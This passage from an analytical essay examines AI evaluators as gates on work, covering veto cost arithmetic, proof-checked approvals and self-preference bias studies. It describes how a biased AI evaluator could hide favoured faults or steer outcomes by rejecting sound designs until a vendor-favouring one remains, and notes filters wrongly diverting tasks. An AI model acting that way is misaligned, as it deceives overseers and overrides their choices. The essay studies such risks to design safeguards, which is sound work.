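| AI rejects only | 4 | 38 | 42 | 50 | 78 | 438 |
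| AI clears only | 26 | 0 | 26 | 78 | 260 | 2,600 |
| Nothing accepted | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

If a wrongful acceptance is only as bad as a wrongful rejection, the human alone does best. Reject-only becomes the best option once a wrongful acceptance is about 2.4 times as bad, because it prevents 16 wrongful acceptances and adds 38 wrongful rejections compared with the human alone (38/16 ≈ 2.4). This threshold is much lower than talk of catastrophes would suggest, but it depends on the fault rate. If only 0.5% of outputs were faulty, the evaluator would still reject about 40 sound outputs but would prevent only 1.6 wrongful acceptances, so the ratio would have to reach 25.

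Above a ratio of 228, even reject-only costs more than accepting nothing, so the organisation needs better checks or should stop producing this kind of output. With the human alone, this happens above a ratio of 47.5.

The reason to give a human the power to accept is that they catch six of the ten faults the AI misses. A lopsided cost ratio is not enough by itself, because above a ratio of 3.8 the AI deciding everything costs less than the human alone. The six faults account for the whole difference in how many faulty outputs get through, both between reject-only and an AI that does both, and between clear-only and the human alone. If the human catches only 5% of the AI's misses but still finds 30 of the 50 faults overall, the six become half a fault. Reject-only then lets 9.5 faulty outputs through and clear-only 20.5, so it hardly matters whether anyone reads the outputs that the AI passed.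 Clear-only looks pointless in the table because the table leaves out the cost of the human's time. The human reads 922 outputs under reject-only to catch those six faults, but only 78 under clear-only.

This count applies only if every block is final. If the approver can lift blocks, and judges blocked outputs no better than any others, they will release 16 of the 40 faulty ones along with the 38 sound ones. The number of faulty outputs accepted then returns to 20, the same as with no evaluator. A hold, which the approver can lift, improves on having no evaluator only if the evaluator's stated reason helps the approver see the fault. If the reason raised their catch rate on blocked outputs to 95%, only six faulty outputs would get through in total and no sound output would be lost. The hold would then do less harm than the veto as long as a wrongful acceptance was less than 19 times as bad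 as a wrongful rejection.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses another option, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides if they differ. With the example's figures, 12.8 faulty outputs would get through, no sound ones would be lost, and the second person would read 60 outputs. This procedure beats a reject-only veto up to a ratio of about 4.3. All of these figures assume that the checkers err independently, which may well not be true of two people from the same team.

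### An urgent patch, an epidemic and a deletion

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers against a critical flaw in React Server Components, a web technology (Cloudflare, 2025). It released the protection gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it, so engineers turned the tool off using a system that updates every server within seconds. That change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed in the code for years. The resulting outage affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries and lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers undid the change.

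For an emergency patch, a wrongful rejection leaves customers open to attack. A wrongful acceptance causes an outage until someone reverts the patch, and the hole stays open whether the faulty patch is accepted or rejected. Suppose the extra exposure from a wrongful rejection costs half as much as the outage. The threshold for blocking is then 33%. In the example, 51% of the outputs the evaluator rejects are faulty (40 of 78), so its block is still right even if no human has time to look. If the exposure costs twice as much as the outage, the threshold is 67%, and the team should release the patch despite the block. In the extreme case Elkan describes, accepting is better than rejecting even when the output is faulty, so the best policy is to accept everything.

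In an emergency, teams tend to approve every related change with little scrutiny, when only one or two are urgent enough to justify that. Cloudflare's outage came from switching off a test tool, a change that by itself protected no customers. An evaluator that held that change for ten minutes would probably have done very little harm.

Cloudflare seems to disagree that wrongly blocking an individual web request does less harm than wrongly letting one through. It announced, among other remedies, that a corrupt configuration file should no longer cause its systems to drop requests. They would instead fall back on a known good state or pass the traffic without scoring it. An unchecked request is usually harmless, whereas dropping millions of them is an outage.

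Drug approval has the best-developed arithmetic. Trial designers usually fix the share of ineffective drugs that they would wrongly approve, and then minimise the opposite error, as *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) explains. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead calculated the share that would minimise expected harm, using US data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, they arrived at 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer they arrived at 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the standard. (These are shares of ineffective drugs that would win approval, and not the probability p in the threshold rule.)

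In an epidemic, the comparison depends on time. *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks* (Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues, 2020) models both errors. In its model, approving a useless drug does harm because people who trust it stop taking precautions, and rejecting a good drug allows all the infections and deaths it would have prevented. When each infected person infects four others instead of two, the best rate of wrongful approval rises from 7.1% to 17.3%, and the best trial size falls from 242 patients in each arm to 158. The exact figures depend on the assumption that one death is as bad as 100 infections.

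Their model also penalizes correct approvals that come late, which the table above does not. Under a reject-only design, every sound output waits for a person, including the 912 that the evaluator did not reject. In an emergency, that wait could do more harm than the 38 wrongful rejections.

During the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health officials had to weigh the risk of using a vaccine that might fail against the risk of withholding one that might work. The outbreak was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, but the only vaccine available at scale, Ervebo, was made for a different species. *Can a Vaccine Built for One Ebola Virus Stop Another?* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization recommended in August that researchers give Ervebo priority in a clinical trial. Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option* reports that Médecins Sans Frontières, the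 medical charity to which Epicentre belongs, wants much wider access, since vaccines made for this virus are unlikely to be available soon. A trial is a middle option between accepting and rejecting the vaccine. It gives some people the possible benefit, limits the harm if the vaccine fails, and produces evidence for a later decision. Software teams do something similar when they release a change to 1% of users. If an AI evaluator has doubts about a change, a limited release like this might be more sensible than a block.

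Deleting a company's only copy of its customer records is the opposite case. A wrongful rejection means paying for another day of storage, while a wrongful acceptance may be impossible to repair. If the wrongful acceptance is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%, but 0.4% of the outputs accepted under reject-only are faulty. Getting below 0.1% would take two more people who each catch 60% of the remaining faults independently of everyone before them, which is unlikely. It is easier to make a wrongful deletion less harmful by having the system hide the records and erase them only after 30 days. Anyone who notices the mistake in that time can undo it, and the ratio falls far enough that an evaluator and one attentive human are sufficient.

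## Why showing a fault is easier than showing there is none

The arithmetic above uses only the evaluator's verdict, but an evaluator can also give its reason for rejecting work. The second premise is that a person can check that reason much more easily than they can check an approval, because one example proves that a fault exists.

### One line of code

Suppose a shop's website lists a customer's orders, 20 to a page, and a coding assistant rewrites the line that works out how many pages to show:

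pages = orders // 20 + 1

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so with 45 orders the line gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is right. The AI evaluator rejects the change and comments that 40 orders also give 3 pages, the last of them empty. The human approver confirms this in ten seconds by doing the sum, without having to trust the evaluator, know how it found the case or read the rest of the change.

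Now suppose the evaluator had missed the fault and had the power to approve. Its approval would amount to the claim that the line is right for every number of orders. An approver who wanted to check that might try 45, 7 and 133, and all three come out right. The line fails only for multiples of 20, so ten randomly chosen cases miss the fault about 60% of the time. In general, if a fault shows on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

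(1 − q)ⁿ

and it takes about 3/q tests to bring that chance below 5%. That means 60 tests here, and three million for a fault that shows on one input in a million. Attackers look for the one input in a million on purpose, so even three million random tests may be poor protection.

In written work, too, a rejection is easier to check than an approval. If an evaluator rejects a report because a quotation is not on the page it cites, the approver can check this by opening one page. If the evaluator approves a report with 60 citations, the approver has to open 60 pages to check the citations, and then still has to check the rest of the report.

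### Objections that are hard to check

The author of the change repairs the line:

pages = (orders + 19) // 20

With the new line, 40 orders give 2 pages and 45 give 3, but a customer with no orders gets zero pages, where the old line gave one. That is a fault if the site is supposed to show a page reading "You have no orders yet", and we can't tell that from the code. The evaluator can show the input, but the approver has to ask whoever decides what the site should do.

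Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, which break rules that the developers left implicit. An oracle here is anything that distinguishes a good run of a program from a bad one. A crash works as an oracle for almost any program, because hardly any program is supposed to crash, but logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Showing a fault therefore means showing both an instance and the rule it breaks, and the approver can check the fault quickly only if both are clear.

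Objections differ a good deal in this respect:

| The evaluator's objection | What the approver has to do |
|---|---|
| "40 orders give 3 pages" | Do one sum |
| "The quotation is not on the cited page" | Open one page |
| "An empty list should still have a page" | Ask who decides |
| "The report never gives the number of dropouts" | Search the whole report, or ask the author to point to the passage |
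| "This may fail under heavy load" | Run a load test, or repeat the inspection |
| "This function is hard to follow" | Form an opinion of their own |

The fourth objection says that something is missing, which is a claim about the whole document. Confirming it takes as much work as confirming an approval, but the author can easily refute it. The last two objections don't point to any specific fault. If the evaluator can block work on such grounds, the approver must either redo the inspection or defer to the evaluator, and the second premise does not support the block. A sensible rule would let the evaluator hold an output only when it cites an instance of the fault and the rule broken, and otherwise only flag it.

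Confirming a fault can take skill even when the evidence for it is well presented. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to look for security holes in open-source software. Anthropic reports that six independent security firms, with a little help from its own staff, assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated most serious, and 1,587 of them (90.6%) were real. But according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates by 22 May, which Anthropic blamed on a shortage of people to do it. So even if it is easier to check that a fault exists than that there is none, checking 20,000 reported faults can still be too much work. Where the model found nothing, the firms had no individual claims to test.

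### How often AI criticisms are correct

Scientific papers are a harder test, because a criticism of a paper can seldom be checked with a single calculation. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models of late 2025. The models could open the supplementary files and any submitted code. They could make up to five criticisms per paper and had to support each with quotations.

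The scientists counted a criticism as correct if the issue existed in the paper and the reviewer had put it clearly. On the average paper, 86.2% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2 were correct, compared with 83.7% from Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The best human reviewer of each paper reached 92.3% and the worst 79.1%. The AI reviewers had to back every criticism with quotations, but they were still wrong more often than the best human, though less often than the worst. Their correct criticisms were on average more significant than those of the best human. Of all the AI criticisms, 26% had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of these were correct.

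Three weaknesses accounted for most of the mistakes. The models had too little knowledge of subfield conventions, lost track of material across long papers and their supplements, and overstated minor issues. Losing track of material probably leads to false claims that something is missing.

One of the AI criticisms concerned a method for simulating molecules, whose code passed a matrix to a standard solver without first checking that the matrix was suitable. The AI reviewer ran the same step on an unsuitable matrix, and the solver failed. Anyone can repeat that run, but it does not show whether the fault matters, which depends on whether the simulations in the paper ever come near such a matrix.

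Scientists also agreed less on importance than on correctness. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or insignificant. Part of the gap arises because the question about importance had three possible answers instead of two. The measure of agreement beyond chance that Kim and colleagues prefer for such lopsided data still shows a gap (0.82 for correctness, 0.44 for importance), but Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, is about 0.3 for both.

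However, all 82 papers went on to appear in the journals, even though every AI review contained at least two criticisms and the average was 4.2. An evaluator that rejected a paper for any correct criticism would have turned away nearly all of them. For work of this kind, deciding whether to reject means judging how much a fault matters, and a human can check that judgement only by making it again. The scientists also spent 469 hours checking the criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each.

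### What an AI judge's silence is worth

When the evaluator raises no objection, the approver has nothing to check and can only consider how often the evaluator would have objected if there had been a fault. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Consensus* (October 2025). They had 14 language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, write comments to help high-school students correct 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts reviewed the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program. All 14 models then judged the comments. Each judge received the exercise, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, and had to analyse a comment before giving its verdict.

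Most judges recognised valid comments more than 96% of the time and invalid ones less than 25% of the time. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would judge about 91% of all comments correctly. Accepting every comment unread would give about 92.5%, so a judge can have high overall accuracy while checking almost nothing. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the researchers' own group, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, more than any other judge.

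Jain and colleagues then combined the judges' verdicts. A simple majority vote, which required at least eight of the 14 judges to accept a comment, caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Their *minority veto* counts a comment as invalid if at least four judges object, even if all the others approve. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The reasoning is that a few objections should outweigh approvals from judges who approve nearly everything, because those approvals carry little information.

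Giving every judge a veto would have blocked too many valid comments and still let some invalid ones through. All 14 judges were right on only about 58% of the valid comments, so a single objection or missing answer would have blocked up to 42% of them. Meanwhile, 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. If each judge had caught 20% of the invalid comments independently of the others, all 14 would have missed only about 4%.

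The table applies these rates to the running example, in which 5% of outputs are faulty. The row for a typical judge uses 25% and 4%, which are better than most of the judges' actual rates. The last row counts missing answers on valid comments as objections.

| Evaluator | Catch rate | Sound outputs rejected | Chance of a fault after silence | Chance of a fault after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
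| Running example | 80% | 4% | 1.1% | 51% |
| Typical judge | 25% | 4% | 3.9% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 15% |
| Four objections out of 14 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 27% |
| One objection out of 14 | 74% | up to 42% | 2.3% | 8.5% |

A typical judge's rejection raises the chance that an output is faulty from 5% to 25%. If the judge doesn't reject the output, the chance falls only to 3.9%, so an approver would be wrong to relax because of it. But three out of four rejections are still mistaken, so the approver needs a reason for each one that they can check.

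This imbalance depends on the evaluator, whereas finding one fault is easier than ruling out all of them for any evaluator. If an evaluator objected to nearly everything, its rejections would be nearly worthless as evidence, but its failure to object would be informative. An evaluator has to catch more than 90% of faults for its silence to cut the odds of a fault to a tenth. Its rejection raises those odds at least tenfold even if it catches only half of faults, as long as it wrongly rejects no more than 5% of sound outputs.

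Jain and colleagues studied one task, and much stronger models have appeared since. Results from 2026 vary by task. The best system found 71% of Litvak's planted errors, but the best AI reviewer of instruction files for coding agents reproduced only 3.9% of the experts' concerns. Language models therefore don't always have low catch rates, but an organisation can't assume a high one, so it has to measure the rate on its own kind of work.

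The rule of four objections needs similar care, because Jain and colleagues did not mean it as a gate. They chose it because it gave the best estimate of how often each model's comments were valid, and they needed human-labelled data to make that choice. They could also correct the estimate for the judges' known errors. Almost 10% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and the minority veto in effect counts these as non-objections. In a gate, that would let unexamined work through.

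### Approvals that a machine can check

A person can rely on one kind of approval, a proof, without repeating the inspection. Someone first writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the repaired line of code should do. The specification could be that the number of pages is the smallest whole number p for which 20 × p is at least the number of orders. Any number of orders can be written as 20k + r, where k and r are whole numbers and r is between 0 and 19. The line gives k if r is 0 and k + 1 otherwise. Both results match the specification, so these two cases show that the line is correct for every possible number of orders.

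A *proof checker* is a program that verifies each step of such an argument. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is small, which makes it much easier to trust than the AI. An approval that comes with a checked proof is like a rejection that comes with a failing input, since in both cases the approver can rely on the evidence without relying on whoever produced it.

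Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a project with the formal-methods company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs and watches for crashes. Claude turned a test that had passed on the inputs tried so far into a claim about every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not establish the claim. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports the length given in its title. People don't have to read all those lines, because the checker in the Rocq proof system checked them.

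EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget, a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They do not cover functions that the test programs never call, and they do not rule out wrong answers that cause no crash, so the page counter that gives 3 pages for 40 orders would pass. The restriction to RISC-V may matter less in future, because Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common and harder to model.

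A checked proof can also be correct without showing that the code does what it should. Vaughan (2026) describes about 77,700 lines of AI-written security software for which a prover had confirmed 49,280 conditions. In one part, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, the coding agent had fixed a value that was right only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof passed, because the conditions described what the code did rather than what the published standard required. A few failures on test cases with known answers from NIST, the US standards agency, were enough to reveal the fault.

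Other faults lie outside the part that the proof covers. kirancodes.me describes a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, another proof system. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a later test ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in its own code. The test did find two bugs, one in a part of the program that nobody had specified and the other in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that the proof relied on.

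The human approver's work therefore moves from the code to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs but don't yet answer whether the code is correct, because choosing the specification and the assumptions has become the bottleneck. Succinct, a cryptography company, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a mistake in the definitions its proof relied on had weakened one of the theorems. Its staff found most such problems only after they had built a tool to make the definitions easier to read. In the page-count example, the specification is one sentence, and an approver who reads it carefully can notice that it gives a customer with no orders no page. The checker can't catch this, because the specification requires zero pages in that case.

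An organisation can accept a checked proof in place of human inspection for whatever the specification covers, and have people inspect the rest. The security firm Trail of Bits did something like this when it reviewed part of the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and proves that they ran correctly. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that the firm found an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The firm also produced 95 machine-checked proofs for a large part of Miden's core library, so reviewers could spend their time on the procedures that no proof covered.

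## What an untrustworthy evaluator could do with only a veto

Few outputs come with a proof that a machine can check, so the approver usually depends on an evaluator that may be biased. The evaluator may judge work by a copy of itself less strictly, or its training may have made it prefer certain products. The third premise is that such an evaluator does less harm with only a veto than with the power to accept work. The table lists what it could do under each of the four designs.

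| Design | Put a faulty output into effect | Stop a sound output | Influence which version takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments only | No, but it can leave a fault unmentioned | No | Only if people or authors follow its comments |
| AI rejects only | No, but it can let a fault through to the human | Yes | Yes, by blocking every version but one |
| AI clears only | Yes | No, because a human then decides | Yes, by accepting its favourite at once |
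| AI does both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose ten of the 50 faulty outputs in the running example contain a fault that the evaluator favours and never reports. If it can accept work without human approval, all ten take effect. If it can only reject work, the ten go to the human, who catches six of them, assuming as before that they catch 60% of faults. An evaluator that reported this fault as often as any other would have cut the remaining four to about one, so hiding the fault does harm. But the human would also have let four through with no evaluator. An evaluator that hides faults but has only a veto is therefore no worse than having none, as long as the human reads as carefully as they would without it.

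A person whose sound work is blocked will complain, but an AI author usually just submits another version, which gives the evaluator another power.

### Choosing by elimination

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to design a system for storing customer records. The agent's first nine designs are sound and would cost about $5,000 a month to run, but the evaluator blocks them all. Each objection is true but minor. For example, one design has no backup schedule, and another would be slow on busy days. The tenth design would cost $8,500 a month and runs on services that the evaluator's developer sells. The evaluator does not object to it. The human approver sees only this design, finds no fault and accepts it.

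The evaluator picked the tenth design by rejecting the nine better ones, without approving anything. The approver's inspection did not prevent this, because the approver was looking for faults and the tenth design has none. It is only worse than the nine designs the approver never saw. An evaluator will also rarely run out of objections, since the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study criticised every paper they read.

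How easily this works depends on how often the generator, the AI that writes the designs, produces something the evaluator favours. If one design in ten uses the favoured services, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of ten attempts will use them, and with no limit on attempts one eventually will. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that selection can only return what the generator produced, so finding a rare bad output takes many draws. The evaluator can shorten the search by giving reasons. If it objects that the design "should use a managed storage service", the generator may include one on its second attempt.

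### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this kind of power. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. Voters can accept the proposal or fall back on an amount fixed by law. The worse the fallback, the larger the budget they will approve. In Oregon, a school district's fallback depended on what it had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts that had spent little then would later have larger budgets, because their voters had more to lose by refusing.

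Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review the models that grew out of this work. In the simplest one, people judge an outcome only by its distance from their ideal. Someone whose ideal is p and whose fallback is q, with q below p, accepts anything between q and

2p − q

Suppose the approver would ideally spend $5,000 a month on the storage system, and the existing one costs $1,000 and is much too small. They will accept anything up to $9,000, which is as far from their ideal as the existing system is, so the $8,500 design passes. If the existing system cost $4,000 and was nearly adequate, their limit would be $6,000 and they would refuse the design. An evaluator that picks a design by rejecting the others therefore has the most freedom when the company badly needs something new.

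The evaluator doesn't write proposals, but if a generator keeps supplying varied ones, the evaluator decides which of them reaches the human. This gives it much the same power as the superintendent.

An untrustworthy evaluator may even gain by blocking work it would otherwise accept. In one of Cameron and McCarty's examples, policies are points on a line. The current policy is 0, Congress wants 1, and the president wants 0.6. Congress suspects that he may be an extremist who wants 0.25 and would accept nothing above 0.5. The president prefers a bill at 1 to no bill, because it is 0.4 from his ideal instead of 0.6. But if a veto would lead Congress to offer 0.5, which is only 0.1 from his ideal, he should veto as long as the chance that no bill then passes is below 60%. When an AI generator resubmits within minutes, the chance that no version passes is close to zero, so an evaluator with its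 own aims risks almost nothing by rejecting work until it gets a version it prefers.

Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, no uncertainty, a setter who knows what the voters want, and no rival proposals. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that their model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. An evaluator may know little about the approver's preferences, and the approver can refuse the tenth design and ask for an eleventh, although the eleventh has to get past the evaluator too. In theory, repetition is not much of a safeguard either. According to Cameron and McCarty, repeated offers lead to the same result as a single offer if both sides know each other's preferences. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes a series of proposals, each voted on against whatever the last vote left in place.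 Under a condition that holds in many settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome wherever the series starts. This result concerns a group of voters, so it applies more to a committee of approvers than to a single approver.

These agenda setters all pursue an aim, but an evaluator can have the same effect without one. If it finds familiar work more convincing, it will block unfamiliar designs more often, so the designs that reach the human will tend to be familiar.

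### Do AI judges favour their own work?

A judge may rate its own answers higher than other answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing the two sets of scores can therefore suggest a bias that does not exist. More careful studies compare the judge's verdict with a known right answer, or keep the work fixed and change the judge.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a reject-only gate. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests, whose true results the researchers knew. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed test as passed. They then divided the judge's rate on its own programs by its rate on programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

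The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and about 20 for GPT-5, while Qwen 3 235B showed no favouritism (0.83). GPT-5's own mistakes might be harder to spot, so the researchers also compared programs of similar difficulty, and its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-5's overall ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other developers' failures. It can't have wrongly passed more than 100% of its own failures, so it must have wrongly passed at most about 5% of theirs.

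Claude Sonnet's smaller ratio would have a larger effect on an evaluator that starts with a higher error rate. If judging its own work made the evaluator in the running example miss 1.78 times as many faults, it would miss about 18 of the 50 instead of 10. The human would then let about seven through instead of four.

Newer models show a similar tendency when they rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models did not know who wrote each answer, and telling them reduced the gap slightly, so hiding the author's name is not a remedy.

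However, a gate has to decide whether each output is good enough rather than rank them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, so it is hard to say whether a gate built on this model would be lenient towards its own work. Ansari and colleagues had also not finished the doctors' review that would show which rankings were right.

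Models also favour text written by other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of openly available models, with no model judging its own text. Support for an answer was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, because the effect shrank by 61% after adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a comparison in seven languages, found favouritism in nine of twelve pairs of related judges and writers, measured against human preferences and unrelated judges.

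Some tests found little or no bias towards an evaluator's own model. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3.1 consistently favoured its own family when scoring AI-written explanations of how parts of a neural network work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed 117 papers that the agents had written, and differed far more in overall strictness than in how they treated their own papers. The bias is therefore common but uneven, so an organisation has to test for it on its own kind of work. It can plant the same faults in work by the evaluator's own model and by another model, then compare how often the evaluator catches them.

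### Limiting the damage

The approver in the storage example needed something to compare the tenth design with. Showing them all ten would solve this but require ten times the reading. A rule that requires less reading is to show the accepted design beside the first one, which the generator wrote before the evaluator had blocked anything. The approver would then see that the first design costs $5,000 and the accepted one $8,500, and ask what the extra $3,500 pays for. The rule is weaker if the generator has already learned what the evaluator likes. The approver would also see the evaluator's true objection to the first design, and may take it more seriously than it deserves.

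A cap on resubmissions limits how far the evaluator can shift the outcome. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives a formula for picking the best of n samples, which implies that no output becomes more than n times as likely as before. The same limit holds for a gate with n attempts if the generator behaves the same way on each one, because an output can pass only if it turns up in one of them. If 1% of designs contain a weakness that the evaluator favours, a cap of three attempts keeps the chance of getting such a design below 3%, whereas 100 attempts would raise it to 63%. A cap does much less against common features. If 30% of designs have the feature, three attempts will include at least one such design 66% of the time.

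If a task is dropped after the last attempt, the evaluator can stop any project by objecting three times. Sending every attempt to a human, along with the objections, is better. The evaluator then has no reason to keep rejecting work until it gets the version it wants, because it no longer controls what the human sees. Someone has to count attempts per task, since an agent could otherwise start again by opening a new request. The last attempt may also pass too easily. In the simulated peer review of *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers rewarded revisions disproportionately.

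An evaluator from a different developer is less likely to favour the author's work. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model whose judgments could be swayed by cues such as a false appeal to authority. A second opinion from GPT-4o did better than one from another Qwen model on three of four such biases. But Li and Hai found that models from different families still share errors. Among the judges of product data in *SynthAVE* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. If those figures held for faulty outputs, a second evaluator that misses 20% of faults on its own would catch 38% of the first one's misses if it came from the same family and 53% if not. It would catch 80% if its errors were independent of the first one's.

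Adding more judges soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that even 32 judges were worth only about two on similar tasks. The panel improved when the researchers replaced some of the most accurate judges, which duplicated one another, with less accurate ones. Like a human, a weaker judge can be the better second check if it fails on different cases.

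A second evaluator with its own veto helps against silence, because a fault gets through only if both evaluators let it pass. It doesn't help against elimination, because the first evaluator can still block nine designs and the second can now do the same. The second evaluator is more useful against elimination if it reviews the first one's rejections and any it disputes go to the human with both opinions.

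The third premise therefore holds for a single output, because that output cannot take effect unless the human approver accepts it, whatever the evaluator does. For repeated attempts at the same task, the premise holds only if the organisation limits the number of attempts and shows the approver some of the outputs the evaluator blocked.

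## What wrongful rejections cost

The evaluator in the running example rejects 38 sound outputs in every 1,000. The comparison of the four designs counted each of them as one unit of cost, but the harm varies a great deal. An AI agent may rewrite a wrongly blocked code change within a minute, while an applicant whose mortgage is wrongly blocked may lose the house.

### Lost work, rework, delay and defensive writing

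The most obvious loss is sound work that never takes effect because the author gives up or has no second chance. This loss is usually hard to measure, but the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives a rough idea. At launch, smaller AI systems called filters checked requests to the model and sent any they blocked to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports the effect on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. On the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, it passed 22.8%, close to the 23.8% of its rival GPT-5.5. On the tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over the whole test, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks.

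Wrongful rejections take up people's time even when an AI wrote the output. If an author needs 20 minutes to establish that an objection is mistaken and the approver needs ten to agree, the 38 wrongful rejections per 1,000 outputs take 19 hours to resolve. They also delay the output, and some work loses its value quickly, such as a post about tonight's match that a moderator restores days later.

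Authors also learn what the evaluator objects to. If it blocks any report that contains a figure without a source, a writer who has lost an afternoon this way may start leaving out figures that are hard to source, including correct and useful ones. The reports then pass but are worse, and the loss doesn't show up in the rejection records because the writer cut the figures before submitting. An AI author can adapt within a single task by adding whatever the evaluator last asked for, so a sound 10-line change may grow to 40 lines to handle situations that can't arise.

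### Trying again

A wrongful rejection might hardly matter if the author can resubmit, since an AI agent can produce another version for a few cents. If the evaluator had a 4% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound output and judged each attempt independently, the chance of it rejecting the same output three times in a row would be 0.04³, or about one in 16,000.

But faulty outputs would get three fresh inspections too. An unchanged faulty output would pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so 24 of the 50 would reach the human instead of 10. If the human catches 60% of them, almost ten would take effect instead of four. The organisation would save 38 sound outputs but accept about six more faulty ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful acceptance is less than about 6.6 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

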